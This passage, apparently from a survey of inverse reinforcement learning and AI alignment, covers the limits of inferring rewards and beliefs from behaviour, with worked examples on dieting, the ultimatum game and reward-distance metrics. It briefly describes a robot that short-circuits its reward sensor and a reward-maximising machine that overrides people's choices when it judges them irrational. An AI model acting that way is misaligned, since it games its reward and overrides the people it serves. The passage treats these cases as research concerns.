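| 1 | Yes | Injection only | Injection only | Injection only |
| 2 | No | Injection only | Neither | Tablet only |
| 3 | No | Tablet only | Injection only | Tablet only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | Injection only | Tablet only |
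| Success rate of tablet | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of injection | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, so a grounded system could have either. But with the second drug, the system would choose the injection if it had the first model and the tablet if it had the second. An observer who had watched it treat a million patients in training could not predict which it would choose.

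We can calculate how much the models that fit the data can disagree. Blood pressure was already controlled in 40% of patients, and for them the injection always worked and the tablet worked half the time. The other 60% never had controlled blood pressure in training, so a world model can predict anything about how they would respond. In the worst case for the injection, it would fail for all of them and the tablet would work for all of them, giving overall success rates of 0.4 for the injection and 0.8 for the tablet. In the best case, the injection would work for all of them and the tablet for none, giving rates of 1 and 0.2. The injection's advantage, which Bellot and colleagues call the *preference gap*, can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Measured as the tablet's advantage, its lowest value is −0.8.

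A system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every world model that fits the data, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Their first theorem gives an exact test for cases where someone fixes a variable at a known value z, as the second drug does. Without further information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

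P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d\*(z) E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z)) > 0.

Here Y is the utility, P_d(z) is how often the variable had the value z in training when the system chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest average utility that d could have after the change, and the expression in brackets is the highest that d* could have. For the injection against the tablet, this gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out the tablet. If the system also sees a context c, such as the patient's age, the theorem uses the cases with both c and z and divides each term by the highest probability that c could have after the change.

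The test is easier to pass if the new situation was common in training. Suppose that 90% of patients already had controlled blood pressure, and that among them the injection worked 90% of the time and the tablet 50%. With the second drug, the injection would then succeed at least 81% of the time and the tablet at most 55%, so every grounded system would choose the injection. Observing the system in several training environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

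Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the world model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the lower bounds on the gap fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The observer may also be unsure of the objective. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when the doctors judge a patient healthy. The lower bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, both bounds are −1 and the behaviour is no help.

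### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about whether a system's world model represents its decisions as fair. They count a decision as fair to a person if the model predicts that the person would have received the same utility in a different group. Suppose members of one group receive an average utility of 0.7 from a decision. A grounded model must predict this average correctly, but it could predict any average from 0 to 1 for the same people had they belonged to the other group, so the difference could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the system represents a decision as unfair, or as even approximately fair.

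Behaviour is more informative about harm, which they define by comparing a decision with a default. If utility is either 0 or 1, the expected harm is the probability that the default would have succeeded where the decision fails. Suppose the default is the tablet, which works for 40% of patients, and the decision is the injection, which works for 60%. From these rates alone, the injection might harm nobody, if it works for everyone the tablet would have cured, or as many as 40% of patients, if it fails for all of them. In general, the harm is at least the default's success rate minus the decision's, and at most the smaller of the default's success rate and the decision's failure rate. The formula printed in their theorem gives the same range here, but it can't be right in general because it would put the harm at 1 if both treatments always worked.

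### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Some methods try to infer both an agent's world model and its reward. This needs extra assumptions, because in the two rooms an agent that likes B behaves the same as one that likes A but mixes up the buttons. We could distinguish them by asking each agent to go from B to A, because we would then know what it was trying to do. The first would press "move" and the second "stay".

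Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who misunderstand a machine they are operating. They first observe a user on training tasks with known rewards and estimate what the user thinks the controls do. They then use this estimate to infer what the user wants on other tasks. In the first step, they look for dynamics under which an entropy-regularised agent would have been likely to take the user's actions. Each task has its own value function, but all must be consistent with the same dynamics.

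Reddy and colleagues found that several sets of dynamics usually explain the data equally well. If the only task is to reach one target, for instance, the user's actions are consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Adding tasks with other targets rules this out. They also tried restricting the user's possible mistakes by assuming that the user expects each control to have an effect that one of the controls can really have. A user could then confuse "stay" with "move", but could not expect either button to lead to a third room.

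In simulations, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method inferred the wrong rewards from users' mistakes when it assumed that the users understood the dynamics. It inferred accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues instead gave it estimates of the users' beliefs about the dynamics. They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did. A program could then help the players by working out where they expected each action to take them and choosing the action that would really take them there.

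The method assumes that users act nearly optimally given their beliefs, that these beliefs do not change while they play, and that the observer knows the real dynamics and the rewards on the training tasks. In principle it can work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues say that the right beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

In neuroscience, a method called *inverse rational control* estimates an agent's rewards and its model of the world together, without any tasks whose rewards are known. Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues described it in 2020 in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, and tested it on simulated animals looking for food. Suppose an animal keeps returning to a box that is sometimes empty. It may expect the box to refill quickly, or it may not mind the effort of checking. The method uses a few parameters to describe what the animal expects and how much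 it minds the effort, and finds the values that make its observed actions most probable. It recovered the simulated animals' world models and rewards, even when the animals had mistaken beliefs.

The method assumes that the animal acts rationally given its own beliefs and that the chosen parameters can describe both its beliefs and its rewards. The parameters are identifiable only if changing one affects behaviour in a way that changing the others could not. An experimenter can help identify them by moving the box further away, which makes each visit take more effort but gives the animal no reason to think the box refills more slowly.

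### Refusing money in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose someone refuses an offer of £2 out of £10. They may dislike unfair treatment, or they may care only about money and think refusing will lead to better offers later.

Suppose the same two people play indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9. If one refusal raised every later offer from £2 to £3, it would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = £9. Let p be the probability that the second player gives to this happening, and let f be how much they would pay to avoid accepting an unfair offer this time. They refuse if

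f + 9p > 2.

Two different people would both refuse: one with f = 3 who expects no effect on later offers, and one with f = 0 who assigns a probability of 0.25 to a better future. Varying the offer would let an observer estimate the sum more precisely, but not separate its two parts.

If the players know that this is their last round, refusing can't improve later offers, so the second term disappears and a refusal shows that f is more than 2. Experimenters have often used one-off games between strangers for this reason. Since Werner Güth and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1982, many studies have found that a large share of people still refuse low offers.

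Refusing a bad offer is evidence of a taste for fairness if the players believe they will not meet again and choose accordingly. But someone who deals with the same people every day may have learned to refuse bad offers and may do so here out of habit, without caring about fairness or expecting any later benefit. The refusal then comes from the person's planner, and the inequality does not describe how they chose.

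## Can an objective be inferred when the agent may be irrational?

A man on a diet eats cake whenever someone offers it, even though fruit is always available. One friend thinks he just likes cake. Another thinks he wants to be healthy but has a weak will. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each friend has split his policy into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. The table lists four ways to split the policy.

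| Reading | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the best option | Bringing more cake |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Picks whatever tastes best at the time | Hiding the cake |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake, whatever the rewards are | Nothing makes a difference |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst option | Taking the cake away |

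All four readings predict that he will eat the cake, so any of them is enough to predict or imitate him, but helping him requires choosing among them.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward makes it produce that policy, which is true by definition. A perfectly rational planner can produce every policy if the reward may depend on the action, so no behaviour could then refute the claim that an agent is perfectly rational.

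The theorem's proof is trivial, but the result matters because it means that more observation does not help. When the observer knew the planner, watching the agent in a second environment often settled which reward was right. Here, the policy already covers every situation the person could be in, so every matching pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour in a new environment. For example, moving the cake to the far end of the room or charging £5 for it would not distinguish the rational reading from the contrary one, because the worst option under a reversed reward is always the best option under the original.

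The same gap appears in a Bayesian calculation. The probability of a policy π given a reward R is an average over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

An observer with no view on how probable each planner is cannot calculate this, so they cannot apply Bayes' rule. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

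Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example where the observer even knows the agent's complete algorithm. The agent presses the left button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses the right button until the outsider presses the switch again. Perhaps the agent wants to press the left button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the right button, and the switch frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes what it enjoys. Whether pressing the switch harms the agent depends on which of these is true.

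This becomes a practical problem if a machine can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine maximising a person's inferred reward has an incentive to override the person's choices whenever it infers that they are less than fully rational. If it infers that the dieter is weak-willed, it would lock up the cake. If he is in fact rational, the machine has taken away something he wanted while counting this as helping him.

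### How much could a mistaken helper lose?

*Regret* is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann take a lower bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies the different problem of machines whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward reading. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether to stay in the shower or bake cakes, because the reading for either activity may be false.

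If a helper knows nothing about the planner, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible, whatever it does. To prove this, for any reward R, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could achieve under it. If the helper's policy achieves a total of x, its regret is M − x. The negative of R fits the person's behaviour equally well. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the helper gets −x, so its regret is x − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. M − m is also the largest regret possible under R, so choosing the R that maximises it proves the result.

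Suppose the dieter gets 1 from cake and −1 from fruit, or the reverse. A helper who always serves cake has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, only one of which is worth being in. Without information about which one, no policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable reward.

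The bound covers the worst case, including rewards that nobody would take seriously. A helper who is 99% sure that the man likes cake can serve it with an expected regret of 0.02. But the helper must get that confidence from something other than the man's behaviour.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the usual preference for simpler explanations using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program length.

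Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour also contain a description of that behaviour, since we can run the planner on the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for a matching pair. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become one of three *degenerate* pairs:

- The indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This is the habit reading of the dieter, extended to everything he does.
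- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. In the two rooms, this is the act reward.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

Suppose the shortest matching pair takes 1,000,000 bits and these conversions add at most 100. Each of the three degenerate pairs then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum. Yet none of them is a believable account of a person, because the first two imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that everything the person does is a mistake.

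A separate result is that behaviour alone does not determine the sign of the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. If p and R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel. The reversed pair is about as short as the original. For example, if the planner contains an instruction to pick the highest total, we can change "highest" to "lowest" and reverse the reward. So even if an observer somehow found the pair that the man's friends would accept, simplicity would give no good reason to prefer it to one in which he hates everything he seems to want.

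Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if none of their conversions adds more than c bits, and they prove their results for such languages. Most ordinary languages should qualify with a small c, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't specify how small c must be, leaving it to intuition. One conference reviewer of their draft asked for an upper limit, because the number of possible programs doubles with every bit, so being "among the simplest" means little if c is large.

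Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run would not affect the indifferent planner, which takes no longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for each action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward's source code, recognise that it contains the policy, and run the policy once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, for instance by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest. The implications for the methods that machine-learning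 engineers use to favour simple models are less clear. An editor's note to Armstrong's essay describes the argument as suggestive for those methods, because the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity.

### Is the explanation people would accept more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that, for a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest and reversing the sign makes little difference to length. They conjecture that the pair people would endorse is much longer than the degenerate ones, but argue for this only informally.

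They mainly argue that an acceptable pair must specify how large each bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An acceptable account of these people would have to include this effect and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

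These arguments show that the acceptable pair is complicated, but the conjecture needs it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which must itself be enormous. Suppose that people do have wants and pursue them imperfectly. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then consist of those wants and that imperfect planner. The degenerate pairs would have to be built from that program and would be slightly longer. In the example above, if the acceptable pair took 1,000,000 bits and a degenerate pair took 1,000,100, a simplicity prior would favour the acceptable one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If the acceptable pair took 1,000,500 bits, the prior would favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. The conclusion depends on a few hundred bits in a million, and no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

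The best defence of the conjecture is that the acceptable pair must generate both the behaviour and a measure of how far it falls short in each situation. This takes a longer program than generating the behaviour alone, unless there is a short way to calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour. The reviewer who asked about c had called this assumption strong and unjustified in the submitted draft, but found it convincing after reading a reply from Armstrong and Mindermann. However, there is a short way to calculate the shortfalls if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the wants as a separate part. Whether it does depends on how brains produce behaviour, but the sign-reversal result holds either way.

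Another objection is that the argument would also undermine simplicity in physics, since a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens fits all the data and needs no initial conditions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, replies with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Choosing this theory over Einstein's would do no harm, because their predictions are the same. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a machine would act very differently depending on which one it used. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a machine that infers that people want heroin, because those who try it go on to seek it, and that everyone else is abstaining by mistake.

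Physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a list of events doesn't give them a useful answer. But they can often set up those conditions and observe the result. However often we offer the dieter cake, we never observe whether eating it was a mistake.

### Would unlimited data make goal inference easy?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without using complexity theory. His *easy goal inference problem* is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open.

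Christiano's argument starts from how a machine would use the inferred objective. A more accurate model of a person is normally a better one, but even a perfectly accurate model only lets a machine do what the person would have done. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this model of errors "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't guide its construction, because a model that treats eating cake as a mistake predicts exactly the same meals as one that doesn't.

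In practice, researchers have assumed simple errors, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions. Christiano accepts that this works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks human decisions come from a complicated mixture of interacting processes, and that describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone asking about a person's values wants to know. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science may show that the question is not well defined. Solving the easy problem therefore requires deciding what counts as a good answer,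 as well as fitting data.

### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that were not learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

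Economists sometimes make such an assumption explicitly. Rawat and Rust describe an analysis of tennis in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form beliefs can take, one can infer from the server's choices what the server believes about the effect of each serve. Few people would dispute that professional players want to win, but for most human behaviour, no assumption about the reward is as uncontroversial.

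The assumptions that people already share are hard to copy, because nobody has written down the rules we use to judge that someone is tired, tempted or showing off. Even an exact account of a bias may not be enough to infer what someone wants. Suppose the dieter gives tomorrow's rewards half the weight of today's and rewards the day after a third. Cake is worth 10 to him today, and fruit is worth 16 tomorrow, in better health. At the table, he compares 10 with 8 and takes the cake. But he would behave the same way if cake were worth 2 and fruit nothing, since the gap is 2 in both cases. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, fruit would be better for him in the first case (14.4 against 10) and cake in the second.

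*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. If an agent does not discount by a fixed factor, there are environments in which every reward can be swapped for another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an agent that does. Since the planner is known in this case, other observations can help distinguish the rewards. If the man had to order lunch a day in advance, he would choose fruit under the first pair of numbers (5.33 against 5 for cake) and cake under the second (1 against 0 for fruit).

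### Could we just ask him?

If the dieter says that he wishes he ate less cake, the remark is also behaviour, so it is part of the policy that a planner and reward have to explain. It seems to support the weak-willed reading, but a rational man who likes cake might say it to please his doctor, and a contrary man would say the opposite of whatever helped him. To treat the remark as evidence about what he wants, a listener has to assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it.

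Trusting what people say about their wants is a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one. People are usually right about things we can check, such as the weather or the time of a train, and the assumption extends that trust to reports we can't check in the same way. It excludes the degenerate pairs for anyone who sincerely says that they care about something beyond their own habits and sometimes fail to achieve it. It is less useful for working out exactly what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, so an observer would still have to decide which answers to believe.

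Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one very unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but someone who could follow her calculations would know whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. They would first need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

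### Requiring the planner to be competent

A good planner should do well with many different rewards, not only the one we attribute to the person. The indifferent planner fails this test because it does the same thing whatever the reward. The greedy planner fails whenever success requires foresight. In the two rooms, for example, it would have no reason to leave A under the place reward, which is zero until the agent is in B. The anti-greedy planner does even worse. The test also excludes the reversal of any competent planner, so it rules out the contrary reading as a general account of the dieter.

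The test doesn't exclude a perfectly rational planner combined with a reward for doing whatever the person does. This pair is also short and fits all behaviour, but it treats every mistake as a preference. The test doesn't settle individual cases either. Suppose a planner serves every reward well except where cake is involved, when it does the reverse. That planner is still competent almost everywhere, so we can't tell whether the man loves cake or hates it.

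In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one reader suggested also requiring the reward to be simple, which would exclude a reward that lists everything the person does, but then noticed that this tends to select simple subgoals, which are useful for many purposes but which nobody wants for their own sake. *Goal-directedness*, another online essay, describes a similar failure with a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. Wanting sugar explains its flight fairly well, but by reasonable measures of accuracy and simplicity, wanting to be in the trap explains it better.

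Another reader argued that even one example of ordinary behaviour rules out many bad rewards. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, instead of stabbing themselves, presumably did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward takes at most one bit of information, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. In his view, adding constraints until only the right one is left would be the same as writing it by hand. The reader thought a few sensible constraints might be good enough, but neither of them had a worked-out set to test. They disagreed partly because the answer depends on the purpose, since a few constraints may be enough for a kitchen assistant that never stabs anyone, but a machine with wide powers would need a reward that is right even in situations no one thought to include.

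### Definitions of agency that exclude degenerate pairs

One can restrict what counts as having a goal instead of restricting planners. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

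This definition excludes the indifferent pair, because a reward of zero predicts nothing and scores zero, but it doesn't exclude the reversed sign. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal scores as highly as one that does as well as possible, so the hypothesis that the mouse is trying to avoid the cheese also scores 0.19. They suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than random, which would remove the tie by assuming that agents don't systematically fail. The definition also doesn't exclude the reward for doing whatever the agent does. If goals may refer to the agent's own actions, a completely predictable agent gets the maximum score for that reward. Considering only goals about the cheese avoids this, but the observer then has to know in advance what the mouse might care about.

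*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes that a goal should count only if it describes the behaviour simply and directly. "Do what this model of the person would do" fails because restating a description of behaviour as a goal only makes it longer. A stricter version would require the goal to be much shorter than any policy that achieves it equally well. A chess program passes easily, because the rules for winning fit on a page, while a policy for playing well is far longer. All three degenerate pairs fail, and a person might too. The essay accepts that there may be no goal that expresses human decisions in this sense, in which case the definition would assign the dieter no objective rather than a bad one.

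### Learning biases from data

If the observer can limit the planners to a short list, or find some cases where the reward is known, data become useful again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn a person's systematic biases while keeping the learned planner close to optimal. It found that this might be possible, but tested it only on simple simulated problems and concluded that practical use with neural networks would need better planning methods. Armstrong and Mindermann welcomed this line of work as a promising first attempt. The approach relies heavily on the normative assumption that the planner is near optimal, so it would mislead the observer about anyone whose behaviour is far from optimal.

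*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether the behaviour of people using AI systems can reveal confirmation bias, which it describes as learning faster from welcome feedback than from unwelcome feedback. It argues that passive observation cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in another where the feedback is on a different scale, because the two can behave identically. For example, someone who gives good news twice the weight it deserves will change their mind just as much as an unbiased person who receives good news that is twice as informative. The paper proposes that the system intervene. In this example, if the system supplies news whose strength it knows, it can tell the two people apart.

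This works because the observer has already assumed that the user is trying to form accurate beliefs and can go wrong in only one way. Without that assumption, a user who overreacts to good news might just enjoy being optimistic, and the experiment would measure a preference instead of a bias. The same holds for any list of planners short enough to test. The observer can use data to choose among them, but if the person's real planner differs even slightly from every planner on the list, the reward inferred with the best one may be wrong.

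## How much does a slightly wrong model of the agent distort the inferred objective?

Nobody chooses exactly as a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent would, so an observer who applies one of these models to a person is using a *misspecified* model, meaning one that differs from how the person really chooses. Whether a nearly right model always leads to a nearly right reward depends largely on which rewards the observer is willing to consider.

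Skalse and Abate formalise the problem with two behavioural models. The agent turns its reward into a policy by a rule g, while the observer believes the rule is f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward that would produce the observed policy under f. The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if this reward is within a distance ε of the true one, whatever the true reward is. The definition also requires that f and g differ and that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the observer never sees behaviour its model rules out. Finally, the observer must come within ε of the true reward when f is correct, which excludes cases where two errors cancel.

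### The distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number would be misleading. Multiplying the place reward by 100 changes every non-zero number in it but none of the agent's preferences. A reward of 0.001 for being in B and a reward of 0.001 for being in A are almost the same numerically, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use one of the STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which *STARC* (2023) introduced. The calculation has three steps:

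1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, which is the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. A reward of zero stays as it is.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In the two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first step turns the place reward into −0.47 for "stay" in A, 0.02 for "move" in A, 0.47 for "stay" in B and −0.02 for "move" in B. Dividing this vector by its length gives −0.71, 0.04, 0.71 and −0.04. The same two steps turn a reward of 1 for every press of "move" into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Half the distance between the two resulting vectors is 0.71.

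| Other reward | Distance from the place reward |
|---|---|
| The act reward, or 100 times the place reward | 0 |
| The place reward plus 0.1 for each press of "move" | 0.07 |
| The same reward everywhere | 0.5 |
| 1 for each press of "move" | 0.71 |
| 1 for each step that begins in A | 1 |

Two rewards are at distance 0 exactly when they give the same ranking of policies. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the second reward. Their worst-case regret is the most they could lose under the first reward, as a share of the gap between its best and worst totals. This regret is proportional to the distance, up to constants that depend on the environment.

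Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a distance of 0.5 as typical of nearly orthogonal rewards, which express unrelated preferences. But orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart by their formula, as the table shows for the place reward and the reward for moving. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

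### Which mistakes do the standard models tolerate?

For each of the three standard models, Skalse and Abate ask when an observer is certain to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when the inferred reward is certain to rank all policies correctly.

| Model the observer assumes | Best policies are right if and only if | Whole ranking is right if and only if |
|---|---|---|
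| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, except in trivial environments |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes the best actions most often and rules none out | The agent is Boltzmann-rational, at any temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple condition | The agent is entropy-regularised, with any bonus weight |

The *temperature* of a Boltzmann-rational agent sets how strongly its choices depend on reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that, under the Boltzmann model, a wrong temperature is the only mistake that leaves the whole ranking of policies correct. It only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. Under the optimal model, any error affects the answer, because an optimal policy contains exactly the information needed to identify the best policies.

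Suppose an agent cares only about being in B. It takes the better action 90% of the time in A, where it pays attention, and 60% of the time in B, where it is careless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly concludes that "move" is best in A and "stay" is best in B. But the model cannot represent carelessness that varies between rooms, so the observer attributes the difference to the reward. One reward that fits gives 2.34 for each step in B and 0.90 for each press of "move". This reward wrongly implies that the agent likes pressing "move", and its distance from the place reward is 0.26.

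Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models are accurate to within ε if and only if the agent always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the agent's true reward. They concede that this condition is hard to interpret, so they examine some particular mistakes separately.

### Why continuity does not help

A model whose predictions are always close to the agent's policy can still lead the observer to infer a reward far from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that close predictions guarantee an acceptable error only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model has this property, however close the predictions must be and however large an error the observer accepts, short of a complete reversal.

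Continuity means that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. An observer who infers the reward from the policy needs the converse, that similar policies come from similar rewards. Suppose one Boltzmann-rational agent in the two rooms gets 0.001 for each step in B, and another gets 0.001 for each step in A. At a temperature of 1, the first presses "move" in A 50.02% of the time and the second 49.98%, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. An observer would need to see about five million visits to A before the standard error was as small as either agent's departure from 50%.

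Skalse and Abate agree that rewards this close to zero may be unlikely, but they prove that requiring every reward to have a minimum size does not solve the problem. Adding the same potential shaping to both rewards can make them as large as we like without changing the behaviour. We could exclude the example by setting a minimum size for what remains of each reward after removing the shaping. But an agent that chooses almost at random may be nearly indifferent, or it may be careless about something important to it, and we could not tell which from its behaviour alone.

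### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will rarely know a person's discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs from the agent's, however slightly, the observer's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Their theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the three standard ones, and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

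The proof builds on their result about changes of environment, which showed that two rewards can fit the same behaviour at one discount factor but rank policies in nearly opposite orders at another. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer uses 0.89. Two agents can then behave identically even though their rewards are almost 1 apart, compared at 0.89. The observer has to give the same answer for both agents, so it is off by at least about 0.5 for one of them. If we compare rewards at 0.9 instead, the observer's feasible set contains rewards that are almost 1 apart, so its answer would be unreliable even for an agent that matched its model.

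Wrong dynamics have the same effect. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent walks across a grid with a slippery floor. When it presses "right", it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 3 for moving straight right and nothing for diagonal steps. Another loses 1 for moving straight right and gets 2 for each diagonal step to the right. Steps to the left have the opposite rewards. Both agents get an average of 1 for pressing "right", so they behave identically. An observer who believes the floor is dry can't tell them apart, but on a dry floor the first agent would go right and the second would go left.

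These theorems let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state and action, the slippery-floor example cannot occur. If the observer knows that only one kind of step carries reward, shaping cannot turn one candidate into another. The theorems then no longer apply, although the model may still fail for other reasons. In the two-room example, an observer who uses 0.89 instead of 0.9 and considers only rewards for being in a room would infer that B is worth 1.56 more than A per step, when the true difference is 1.54.

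### Reading temptation as preference

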